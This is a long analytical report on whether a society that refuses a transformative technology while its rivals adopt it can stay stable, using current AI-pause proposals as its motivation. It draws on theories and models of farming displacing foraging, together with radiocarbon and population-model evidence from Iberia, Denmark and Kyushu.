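# Can a society stay stable after giving up a transformative technology that its rivals adopt?

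## The question, and what counts as an answer

Technological relinquishment is a society's decision to go indefinitely without a technology it could develop or use. Societies have given up weapons, machines and ways of getting food, sometimes while their neighbours kept them, and historians and archaeologists know a good deal about what happened to those societies. Since 2023 it has also been a practical question in AI policy whether a country that stops developing AI would lose its independence if another country continued.

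Many people in Washington think a country that gave up advanced AI would fall behind rivals that kept building it. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, replied that China would not stop just because the United States did, and could gain a decisive lead. Some people who want AI to slow down share this worry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The first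 reason Amodei lists is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic had just delayed its own next training run by at least six weeks.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, set out the reasoning behind this view before disputing it. On this reasoning, both countries might be better off if both stopped, but whichever stops alone falls behind. Each therefore carries on, even if both believe the race could end in catastrophe. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which pointed out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, shortly after a public call to prohibit the technology.

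The argument against a pause depends on a country both falling behind and losing its independence as a result. A country that stops for long enough will probably fall behind one that does not, but it is much less obvious that it will then lose its independence. Most countries today have no nuclear weapons and build no frontier AI, yet they still govern themselves. Anyone who expects the worst of a pause has to argue that AI is different because a lead in it could grow until the leader can dictate terms to everyone else. That may be right, but it is a claim about how gaps in technology lead to conquest, and there are several thousand years of such gaps to examine.

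### Who refuses, and what it means to last

In this report, the refuser is the group that does without a technology, and the adopter is the rival group that uses it. Displacement is the refuser's loss of population, territory or self-rule to adopters through killing, crowding out, absorption or conquest. A refuser is stable if it keeps all three over a stated period without taking up the technology. It need not be rich, admired or happy with its choice.

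A definition of stability has to specify a period, because almost nothing is stable forever. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec's example is South America, where mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. The competitive ratchet is a similar idea about human societies, that more productive ways of using land replace less productive ones in the long run. By Moravec's account, the marsupials took a few thousand years to disappear, which is quick for evolution but far longer than the ten years a government might want to hold off on AI.

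### Four ways of being without a technology

A society may lack a technology because it refused it. It may never have had access to it, like a people who first saw a gun in the hands of an invader. It may have lost it, for example because the population shrank until nobody knew how to make it. Or it may have agreed with its rivals that none of them would use it. Such an agreement is called mutual restraint, and a group that holds back alone is practicing unilateral restraint.

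People who argue about AI from history often mix these up, but only deliberate refusal directly tests what happens to a country that stops while its rivals carry on. A people that never had the technology made no decision. What happened to them gives some idea of how bad the gap can be, but such peoples usually lacked much else too, often including immunity to the newcomers' diseases, so it is hard to attribute their fate to one missing technology. A society that knowingly refuses a technology is in a better position because it can watch its rivals, buy some of what they make, build other defences and change its mind if things go badly. A country that paused AI in 2026, for example, would still have its engineers and chips.

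Cases of lost technology are hard to interpret because a small, isolated group is more likely to lose both its skills and its land. The loss of skills need not explain the loss of land.

A joint ban is also a deliberate choice, but it tests whether rivals keep their word and whether anyone can tell when they don't. It is poor evidence of how a society that refused alone would fare. Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment is the American decision to abandon biological weapons, a deliberate refusal that the United States made unilaterally and without preconditions. But the decision dates from 1969 and the Biological Weapons Convention from 1972, so at least on paper the United States did not refuse alone for long. It also kept its nuclear weapons throughout, and having another deterrent made biological weapons easier to give up.

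### What can happen to a refuser

There are six outcomes worth telling apart.

1. Displacement by force or by numbers: adopters conquer, kill or crowd out the refusers and take the land.
2. Absorption: the people survive, but as members of the adopters' society, until the refusing group no longer exists as a group.
3. Late adoption: the refuser sees the danger and takes up the technology after all, perhaps in time.
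4. Survival in a place adopters do not want, because it is too cold, too dry or too far away.
5. Survival under an adopter's protection: a stronger power defends the refusers or at least leaves them alone by law.
6. Survival because rivals also refrain.

Absorption is also a form of displacement, though the society's descendants may be numerous long after it has gone. Late adoption is harder to classify. A society that gives up its refusal and survives was not stable by the strict definition, yet a country that pauses AI and resumes in time has kept everything its critics feared it would lose. Protection is also hard to classify, because the protected group keeps its numbers and often its land but governs itself only as long as its protector allows. No large country consists of land that nobody wants, so survival by remoteness has little to offer the United States or China.

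### The proposals

Joy, who was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves and because small groups could use them with knowledge alone. In the essay, Joy rejects defensive shields and escape into space and settles on relinquishment, which includes "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy thought an arms race between rivals over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, since such a race is very hard to end once it starts. Joy also recognised that relinquishment would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in industries far more commercial than military. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and that the world should settle for ethical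 guidelines and responsible oversight.

The next proposals were narrower. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Roussel and colleagues. In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatories at over 50,000. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as former Trump adviser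 Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the aim, but the distinction would hardly matter to a rival that ignored the Statement.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put something similar into law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of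 tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

A country that freezes its AI at today's level keeps a great deal, but the bill might also make the United States give up AI it already has. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate such research. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*,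 argues that by the sponsors' own account the bill would therefore outlaw AI that leading companies already have. If that reading holds, the United States would begin its refusal some way behind its current level, and its rivals would have less catching up to do.

The bill also makes it American policy to seek a worldwide ban by treaty and to use export controls against those who might build superintelligence anyway. That answers only part of ITIF's objection, because the domestic pause would not wait for the treaty. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, had objected to this timing. The United States would be alone in giving up superintelligence until other countries signed the treaty and made it a joint ban, and the historical lessons about giving up a technology alone differ from those about joint bans.

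### How long a refusal has to last

A short pause has an end date. If the leader stops for six months, what matters is the catch-up time, meaning how long a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. When the catch-up time is longer than the pause, the leader loses some of its lead and nothing else. The catch is that six months is not a fixed amount of progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. In the same essay Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, and that an extra year or two would now be worth a great deal. So the time has become more valuable to the side that wants to use it for safety, and also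 to a rival that does not stop. (Amodei's own proposal is to slow progress down, in concert with other companies and governments where possible, and not to halt it.)

A conditional moratorium ends when a specified condition is met. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), whose moratorium would last until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The pause in the September bill would last until the new regulator is operating and its rules are in place. Conditions like these could take a year or two to meet, or much longer if Congress is slow. The scientific consensus that the 2025 Statement calls for could take decades, or never come. A society that accepts such a condition has to stay stable without knowing at the start how long the moratorium will last.

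Permanent relinquishment, as in Joy's essay or the bill's ban on superintelligence itself, has to survive every change of government and every new rival, because a single lapse may undo it.

The same historical case can therefore count for one proposal and against another. Suppose a people did without some weapon for two hundred years and then lost a war to neighbours who had it. This would be evidence against permanent relinquishment. It would also seem to be strong evidence for a ten-year moratorium, although ten years of AI progress might open as wide a gap as centuries did with older technologies, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two timescales.

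### The kinds of evidence

Nine kinds of evidence bear on the question, and every one of them has a hole in it.

- Theories of competition explain why adopters should win in the end, but they rarely come with a timetable.
- Radiocarbon dates and ancient DNA can show when farmers arrived and how much of the local ancestry they replaced, but not whether anybody had refused to farm.
- Archaeologists can find groups that held out against a technology or dropped it, but have to guess at the reasons from what is left in the ground.
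- Written history preserves choices and motives, but the good cases are few and the winners wrote much of it.
- Living communities that refuse technology can explain themselves, but they do it inside states that defend them.
- Surveys of modern technologies cover many cases, but few of those technologies could have decided who ruled whom, and the ones that nobody built are easy to miss.
- Arms agreements come closest to a joint ban on AI, but states tend to give up the weapons they can spare.
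- Formal models of an AI pause make their assumptions plain, but the results hang on numbers that somebody had to pick: Roussel and colleagues, for instance, put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent.
- The record of delays and restrictions in AI itself concerns the right technology, but it covers only a few years and mostly short or partial halts.

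## Theories of why refusers lose to adopters

Twelve thousand years ago everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, and now hardly anyone does. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that farming could not take hold in the dry, very unstable climate of the last ice age, but that it was compulsory in the long run in the steadier climate of the Holocene, the past 11,600 years. In their account, it was compulsory because groups that farmed tended to end up with the land of groups that did not.

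### The competitive ratchet

In this theory, a more productive way of getting food lets the same land support more people, richer people, or both. The people who use it multiply until they fill the new capacity. Once farmland is crowded, some farmers benefit from looking for land across the frontier, where foragers live much more thinly. The farmers may offer to buy the land or persuade the foragers to take up farming. If neither happens, the foragers have to flee, submit or fight a more numerous enemy. Farmers can also harm foragers without attacking them, because farmers hunt and gather too and can use up the game and wild plants that their neighbours live on. When somebody finds a still more productive way to farm, the process repeats at the expense of the less productive farmers.

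"Ratchet" is a good name for this process because it is hard to reverse. A population that has grown tenfold on grain cannot return to hunting unless most of its members leave or starve. Only some refusals end violently. Foragers may instead sell their land or learn to farm, and their grandchildren may be among the farmers who put pressure on foragers in the next valley.

Richerson and colleagues also worked out how long the crowding takes. They use the logistic equation, a standard description of population growth:

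dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of people per square kilometre, K is the number the land can feed, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Growth slows as N approaches K. A population that starts at 1 percent of K, with r at 1 percent a year, reaches 99 percent of K in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles K, the population reaches 99 percent of the new limit in about 460 years. When the model also lets people spread across a map, any one spot fills from nearly empty to nearly full in under 200 years. These times are short compared with the Holocene, so they conclude that the long-run pace depended on how quickly people improved their methods and hardly at all on how quickly they could reproduce. But the times are long compared with a human life, and a forager who met the first farmers in the district could have died of old age before their numbers looked alarming.

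The theory holds only "in the long run", "all else being equal", and where the environment suits the more productive method. Foragers may win some battles. Richerson and colleagues list several things that can delay the process for thousands of years, including a shortage of plants worth domesticating, slow-changing institutions, and ideology. Disease may also stop farmers from multiplying, and a local disease that is deadly to strangers may protect people who could not otherwise defend themselves. In rare cases, farming peoples went back to foraging.

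These qualifications make the theory hard to refute. Foragers held good farmland in California and Australia until Europeans arrived, but the theory can accommodate these cases because it only predicts what happens "in the long run." It does rule out a world in which reversals are as common as advances, and it seems to be right about that. However, it gives no timescale, so it is of little use to a government that wants to know whether it can hold off for ten years.

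### Food per hour and food per hectare

Early farming probably produced less food per hour of work than foraging, though the ratchet seems to need farming to be better. In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated how many calories people get from an hour's work, including the work of processing the food. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution* (Bowles and Choi, 2016) reports that crops like those of the first farmers, grown with similar methods, returned on average 63 percent as many calories per hour as wild foods did for five foraging peoples. Adjusting for the risk of a bad year, or for the months of waiting, lowered the figure to just under 60 percent.

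No one can measure how long farmers worked ten thousand years ago, so most of the crop figures come from twentieth-century villages in places such as Gambia and Borneo, and they cover only cereals. The true ratio for the first farmers could be quite different. Still, the estimate is consistent with skeletal evidence that people in many parts of the world became shorter and less healthy when they began to farm.

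Farming fed far more people per hectare than foraging did. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate by the archaeologist Amy Bogaard that one hectare of wheat, grown with early European farming methods, could supply more than two thirds of the calories a family of five needs in a year. A family would therefore need about 1.5 hectares of wheat. Foragers of the kind that lived before farming used about 60 square kilometres (6,000 hectares) for every five people. If only 1 percent of that land could grow wheat, it would still feed 40 farming families. The foraging family would work shorter days and probably eat better, but it would be outnumbered 40 to 1 in a fight over the land. This comparison overstates farming's advantage, because farmers also need pasture, firewood and fields left to rest. But even at a tenth of that density, there would be four farming families for every foraging family.

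Bowles's estimate is compatible with the ratchet argument of Richerson and colleagues, which requires farmers to get more out of a tract of land than foragers do, even if each farmer works harder for it. The estimate does undermine the idea that people who didn't farm were foolish, because a forager who watched farmers at work had good reason to refuse. But the farmers would have more grandchildren, and so a refuser can be right about which way of life is better and still lose the land to them.

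This does not explain why the first farmers, who had no farming neighbours to fear, took up something that meant more work for less food. The traditional explanation is crowding, but according to Bowles and Choi, populations in the Levant had been flat or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there. They also think land was abundant, whereas Richerson and colleagues believe that people almost always lived close to the limit of what their methods could support. If Bowles and Choi are right, early farmers could expand without encroaching on anyone, and the ratchet would have started to operate only after they had used up the spare land.

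Bowles and Choi's own explanation is based on property customs. Mobile foragers generally share large kills and let any member of the group use its territory. Under those customs, someone who planted a field would have to share the harvest with people who had not helped grow it. Bowles and Choi model this with a game in which people meet in pairs and divide what each has obtained. Some players share, and fight only those with a reputation for refusing to share. The others defend what they acquired and mostly leave other people's goods alone. Losing a fight hurts a player more than winning the prize would help. A person who guards a private store gets into repeated fights if nearly everybody else shares, but rarely has to fight if nearly everybody respects ownership. Each custom is therefore stable once it is common, and a group will switch only if enough of its members change together.

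Farming favours ownership because it is much easier to tell who owns a field or granary than who owns a herd of wild deer. Ownership in turn makes farming worth the trouble. Bowles and Choi suggest that some settled foragers at unusually rich sites developed private property first and could then farm, even though farming gave them no more food per hour than foraging. Data on 870 small-scale societies fit the idea that societies tend to rely mainly on either foraging or farming. About 23 percent of them got at most 15 percent of their food from farming and herding, another 23 percent got at least 85 percent, and only about 21 percent got between 35 and 65 percent. If people had been balancing the returns to an hour of each activity, most societies should have been mixed.

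Bowles and Choi use the model to explain how farming began, not how it spread. But it also suggests that a society without a technology may never have rejected it, because its customs made the technology unworkable before anyone had to decide. Late adoption also looks harder, since foragers who decided to copy their neighbours quickly would have had to change who owned what as well as learn when to sow.

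### A technology that makes both sides poorer

In *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) offer a different explanation of why people might take up farming even if it meant eating worse. Foragers under attack can flee into the forest and lose little. Farmers have houses, animals and stored grain, so they need guards and walls. At Jericho, an early farming settlement, people cut a ditch thirty feet deep into rock without metal tools. But each group's defences also threaten its neighbours, because the men who guard a village can rob the next one and then retreat behind their own wall.

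Their model has two groups of equal size. Each has one unit of labour to divide among hunting, farming and warfare, where warfare means both stealing food and preventing theft. If a group puts an amount of labour *h* into hunting and *m* into farming, it produces

hunting: h^(1−a) / (1−a)  farming: f × m^(1−a) / (1−a)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to extra labour diminish. The number *f* is the productivity of farming relative to hunting. At *f* = 1, the same labour produces the same amount of food either way, and *f* rises as farming methods improve.

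Next comes a contest function, a rule that turns the two sides' military efforts into shares of the spoils. The share of a group's output that its rival steals is

2s / (1 + e^(−kd))

where *d* is the rival's warfare labour minus the group's own. If the two make the same effort, *d* is zero and each loses a share *s*. The number *k* sets how much a difference in effort matters. Take *s* as 20 percent and *k* as 4, purely for illustration. A rival who puts ten percentage points more of its labour into warfare then gets away with 24 percent, and one who puts in ten points less gets 16 percent. Game and crops have their own values of *s* and *k*.

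Each group chooses the split of labour that gives it the most food, adding what it steals and subtracting what it loses, while taking the other group's choice as given. Rowthorn and Seabright look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither group would gain by changing only its own. In the equilibrium they find, the two groups behave identically, so the thefts cancel out, but each group still has to feed its guards.

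As farming improves, both groups shift from hunting to farming. This leaves more of their food exposed to raiders, so each group gains by putting more labour into warfare. Whether people eat less as a result depends on how exposed crops are compared with game, which Rowthorn and Seabright measure as the ratio of *s* × *k* for farming to *s* × *k* for hunting. If this ratio is above 1/(1−a), consumption falls at first as farming improves (as *f* rises) and recovers only when farming has become much better. If *a* is one half, for example, crops must be more than twice as exposed as game for this to happen. Three of the four curves they plot show this dip, with consumption lowest at *f* = 1.08, 1.21 and 1.36, where warfare takes up 22, 33 and 55 percent of all labour, respectively. They call the 55 percent figure extreme and the other two more realistic.

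A group can gain by adopting a technology even when everyone would be better off if nobody adopted it. In an invented example, two bands, West and East, each live on 100 baskets of food a year while both forage. Farming adds 20 baskets to a band's output. If only West farms, it uses 20 baskets' worth of work on guards, who also steal 10 baskets from East, so West ends up with 110. East loses those 10 baskets, uses another 10 on extra guarding, and is left with 80. If both farm, each uses 30 on guards, the thefts cancel out, and each has 90.

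| Baskets for West, then East (invented numbers) | East forages | East farms |
|---|---|---|
| West forages | 100, 100 | 80, 110 |
| West farms | 110, 80 | 90, 90 |

West does better by farming whether East forages (110 baskets instead of 100) or farms (90 instead of 80). The same is true for East, so both farm, and each gets 90 baskets where it used to get 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off than if both had held back. Roussel and colleagues describe a case for racing in AI that has the same structure, then dispute it.

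Rowthorn and Seabright calculate a table of this kind from the model for a small improvement in farming, starting from *f* = 1.1 on the curve with the heaviest warfare. For each unit increase in *f*, a group that adopts the improvement alone gains 2.51 units of food and its rival loses 2.87. If both adopt it, each loses 0.36. Rowthorn and Seabright could not prove algebraically that adopting alone always benefits the adopter once the rival has rearranged its own labour, but it did in all of the more than 370,000 combinations of parameter values they tried.

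In the invented example, an agreement not to farm would be worth 10 baskets a year to each band. Either band could gain another 10 by breaking it while the other kept it, and a band that kept it alone would lose 20. Rowthorn and Seabright therefore think such an agreement would be hard to enforce. They add that the incentive to farm grows with the share of a group's neighbours who already farm, so one group breaking the agreement can lead others to break it too.

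The model may be too pessimistic about whether groups can keep an agreement not to farm. In the model, the groups choose once and nobody can punish a cheat. Real neighbours deal with each other year after year, and a field of barley is hard to hide. Two bands might keep an agreement for a long time if each knew that the other would start planting as soon as it was broken. An agreement among fifty bands, some of them strangers to one another, looks much less likely to last.

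The model also understates what a refuser can lose. Its groups never change in size, and nobody dies or loses land, so the worst that can happen to a refuser is to be robbed every year. Rowthorn and Seabright explain why a group would want to give up its refusal, but explaining why a group that held out might disappear requires something like the ratchet, in which farmers multiply and move in. The dilemma exists only while adoption by both sides leaves both poorer. Once farming is productive enough, both gain from it, and a pact to abstain would mean giving up that gain.

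Rowthorn and Seabright admit that disease in crowded villages, a narrower diet or later population growth could explain the poor health of early farmers. The ditches and walls suggest that defence took a lot of resources, but they don't show that it used up the whole gain from farming.

### From fields to states

Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, propose that societies with more cooperation, coordination and division of labour generally outcompete societies with less, just as farmers outcompete foragers. If so, a farming society might adopt every tool its neighbour has and still lose because the neighbour is better organised, for example in taxation and military command.

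Richerson and Boyd also give a reason why a stronger society might leave a weaker one alone. Conquered people seldom accept their position for good, and holding them down by force can take more resources than a state can sustain. Lasting conquests, like Rome's, usually offer the conquered something besides force, such as a system of law. An adopter that could beat a refuser in war may therefore decide against ruling it. This helps the refuser only if the adopter would have to govern its people to get what it wants, and not if the adopter only wants their land.

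In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general theory called military-economic adaptationism. It holds that people try out many technologies and ways of organising themselves, for many reasons, but military and economic competition limits which of them can last. According to the theory, a society that keeps an uncompetitive combination will sooner or later copy its rivals, fall under their control or shrink into irrelevance, even if nobody foresees or wants that result.

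Many historians and sociologists of technology dislike this kind of argument. Constructivists hold that people shape technologies: engineers, customers, companies and officials fight over what to build and what it is for, and the outcome could have been different. In their view, calling it inevitable hides the choices and the people who made them. Dotson (2015) describes the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism as well recognised, and asks how citizens come to believe that a technology is obligatory or unavoidable. That belief can do harm even if it is false. In a pure prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, because each side adopts the technology no matter what it expects the other to do. But if two countries would both hold back as long as each trusted the other to do the same, convincing them that nobody ever holds back is enough to start the race.

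Dafoe argues that both camps can be right, mostly because they look at different scales. Over a few years within one country, people have many choices. One parliament leaves railways to private companies, another has the state build them, and either may delay for a decade. But over a century, no great power went without railways. The constraint holds only under competition, so people who face little competition can choose more freely.

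A ten-year AI pause is hard to classify on this account. Political choices can still affect the outcome over ten years, but competition between rivals like the United States and China should leave the least room for such choices.

Bagg, a political scientist, makes a more general objection to Darwinian social science. Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to societies in some form, but denies that this would require social scientists to change their practice very much. The objection has force here because even if competition eliminates weak societies, a historian still has to work out, case by case, which weakness caused a society's defeat.

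Some statistical evidence supports the idea that rivalry makes states adopt new technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad note that most countries import most of their technology, and that somebody at home nearly always resists it. Existing industries lobby against it and workers fear for their jobs. Governments often side with them, unless falling behind looks more dangerous than opposing them. Milner and Solstad therefore expected faster adoption when power is spread among more states, since each then has more to fear from the others. They quote Joseph Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." They tested their prediction with twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries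 over two centuries, and found that countries did adopt faster when power was more widely spread.

Stalin acted out of fear of displacement, and most of the pressure on states may work this way, with rulers adopting a technology before anything has happened to them. This makes it hard to judge the risk of refusing by counting how many refusers survived. If the most endangered societies adopt early, the remaining refusers will mostly be those that nobody was threatening, and their survival will be weak evidence about the risk to a country with a powerful rival. Milner and Solstad measured how quickly countries adopted technologies but did not track what happened to the slow adopters.

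Even a decisive technology may take a long time to affect the outcome of wars. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, affect military power broadly but with a delay, because much of the effect comes indirectly, through higher productivity. A country that had refused electricity would probably not have lost its next battle as a result, but a generation later it would have been worse at making nearly everything an army needs. If AI follows this pattern, a country that paused would have years to notice that it was falling behind. However, Amodei reports that AI is now speeding up its own development, so the delay may be shorter this time.

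### Where refusal should fail first

Together, these theories imply which refusers should go under first.

For a refuser to lose, the adopters' advantage should be large and must make them a threat to their neighbors. A technology that lets them feed forty families where one lived before is a threat, as is one that pays for a bigger army, but one that only makes life more pleasant is not. The adopters must also want something the refuser has, or fear what it might do. Foragers on land too cold or dry for crops should therefore outlast foragers on good wheat land, and a small country with nothing worth taking should outlast a great power. Finally, the adopters must be able to reach the refuser. Distance can protect a refuser for a thousand years until the first ships arrive, so a long record of survival in isolation is a poor guide to whether a society will keep surviving.

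These theories would be much less plausible if a refuser had held good land for many generations, without outside help, beside stronger and hostile adopters. They would also be much less plausible if several farming peoples had gone back to foraging and kept their territory.

The theories are least useful where a third party enforces the peace. In Rowthorn and Seabright's model, the two groups have no court to appeal to, and in the ratchet, the frontier has no police. None of these models was built to handle a small group whose neighbours could easily overrun it but would go to prison for trying.

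## How fast farmers replaced foragers: radiocarbon dates and ancient DNA

According to the competitive ratchet, farmers eventually replace foragers, and archaeologists can now estimate roughly how long that took. Radiocarbon dates give an idea of how many people in a region farmed and how many foraged in each century. Ancient DNA shows how much of the later population descended from the region's foragers. Most of this work is about Europe, where farmers with roots in Anatolia (now part of Turkey) began to arrive nearly nine thousand years ago.

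### Counting people by what they left behind

Living things absorb a little radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die. A laboratory can estimate the age of a bone or charcoal from how much is left. The amount in the atmosphere has varied, so the laboratory has to convert its result into calendar years, which gives a range of possible years and a probability for each. A hearth might have a 1 percent chance of dating from each year between 4000 and 3901 BCE.

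To get a population curve, archaeologists add up these spreads for all the dated objects in a region. Ten hearths like that one would add 0.1 to the curve in every year of the century. This "summed probability distribution" assumes that the chance of a sample coming from a given year is proportional to the number of people alive that year (Crema and Shoda, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, 2021). The Max Planck Society's press release *Modelling the demography of agricultural transitions* (2025) summarizes this as "the more dates, the larger the population." The curve gives only relative numbers. It can show that a population doubled, but not whether it went from 5,000 to 10,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

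*Challenges in sample processing within radiocarbon dating* (Becerra-Valdivia, Leal-Cervantes and colleagues, 2019) lists fourteen assumptions made by studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon dates. One is that all ways of life leave equal amounts of datable material. This is a particular worry when comparing farmers with foragers, because a village with houses and grain stores may leave much more to date than a camp used for a month. At the Oxford radiocarbon laboratory, about 10 percent of sites never produced a date, mostly because the samples had too little carbon left. The paper also reports an argument that acid soils in Jutland, the Danish mainland, have destroyed so much bone that the region's dates come disproportionately from shell middens, the refuse heaps of people who ate shellfish. According to Crema and Shoda, converting radiocarbon dates to calendar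 years can by itself create matching peaks on different continents, so a visible peak is not enough to show that a population grew.

### Two populations, two equations

One way round the problem is to begin with a theory of how the populations changed and ask what dates it would have left behind. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, did this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. The farmers take the part of the predators. With H for the number of foragers and F for the number of farmers, and with simpler symbols than the original, the equations are:

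foragers: dH/dt = r₁H(1 − H/K₁) − m₁HF

farmers: dF/dt = r₂F(1 − F/K₂) + a·m₁HF − m₂HF

The first term on each line is the logistic growth that Richerson and colleagues used, with separate growth rates (r₁ and r₂) and population limits (K₁ and K₂) for foragers and farmers. The farmers' rate r₂ is the sum of a parameter for growth among the farmers already there and a parameter for migration from outside.

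The other terms describe what happens when the groups meet. The product HF rises with both populations, so it stands for how often they interfere with each other. The number m₁ sets how quickly contact removes foragers, and m₂ does the same for farmers. A share *a* of the lost foragers have taken up farming, so the first equation subtracts them and the second adds them. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues call m₁ and m₂ mortality, but these numbers cover everyone who leaves the count. The model doesn't distinguish between a forager whom farmers killed, one who caught a disease from them and one who moved to the mountains.

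The equations have four possible long-run outcomes. If foragers can grow by 1.5 percent a year and farmers by 2 percent, the outcome depends on the two loss rates roughly as follows.

| | Farmers lose little from contact (m₂ below 0.02) | Farmers lose a lot (m₂ above 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers lose little (m₁ below 0.01) | Both survive | Only foragers survive |
| Foragers lose a lot (m₁ above 0.01) | Only farmers survive | One group survives, and the starting numbers decide which |

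The foragers' threshold is the value of m₁ at which their losses to contact equal their maximum growth. Suppose the region can feed 1,000 foragers or 1,500 farmers, and count people in thousands. Once farmers have filled the region, F is 1.5, so with m₁ at 0.01 the foragers lose 1.5 percent of their number to contact every year. They can grow by at most 1.5 percent a year, so they just break even. If m₁ is any higher, they die out.

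The farmers' growth rate does not appear in this calculation. If the foragers are going to die out, faster growth makes it happen sooner, because the farmers fill the region earlier. But whether any foragers survive depends on how much a full population of farmers harms them and how quickly they can replace their losses. In this model, a society that refuses the technology can last even if it is permanently outnumbered, as long as it can replace the people it loses through contact.

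Small differences in growth also take a long time to show. If 1,000 foragers kept a constant population while 100 farmers next to them grew by half a percent a year, there would be 165 farmers after one century, 271 after two and 447 after three. The farmers would equal the foragers in number after about 460 years and exceed 3,000 after about 700.

Farmers need a little over three doublings to go from a tenth of the foragers' number to equality, and at half a percent a year each doubling takes about 139 years. A rival that started at a tenth of its opponent's strength and doubled its relative strength every year would reach equality in just over three years.

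### Iberia, Denmark and Kyushu

Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues fitted the equations to three regions, each about 50,000 square kilometres, in eastern coastal Iberia, Denmark, and Kyushu, the Japanese island where rice farmers from the Korean peninsula first settled. They labelled each radiocarbon date as forager or farmer and drew a curve for each group. Then they ran the equations with randomly chosen values, generated as many simulated dates from each run as there were real ones, added the uncertainty of laboratory dating, and compared the simulated curves with the real ones. They kept the 500 closest matches from the first 15,000 runs, varied their values slightly, and repeated the selection through six increasingly strict rounds.

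| Region | Dates used | Mean years until farmers outnumber foragers (95% interval) | Mean years until foragers disappear (95% interval) | Accepted runs in which foragers had disappeared by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | About 97.8% |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 44.6% |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |

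These figures count from a century before the earliest farming date in each region, to allow for earlier farmers who left no trace. Counting from the earliest date itself would make each figure about a hundred years shorter, and farmers in Iberia would then be in the majority after roughly three generations.

In all three regions, the best model runs began with about one farmer for every seven foragers. The farming populations of Iberia and Denmark then grew by more than 3.5 percent a year, which is about the usual maximum for early farmers, so more farmers probably kept moving in. Kyushu's farming population grew more slowly, but its foragers seem to have lost more people through contact with farmers, and fewer of them became farmers. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think the foragers' decline drove the first stage of replacement there more than the farmers' growth did. The estimates for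 individual parameters have wide, overlapping ranges, so these differences between regions are suggestive at best.

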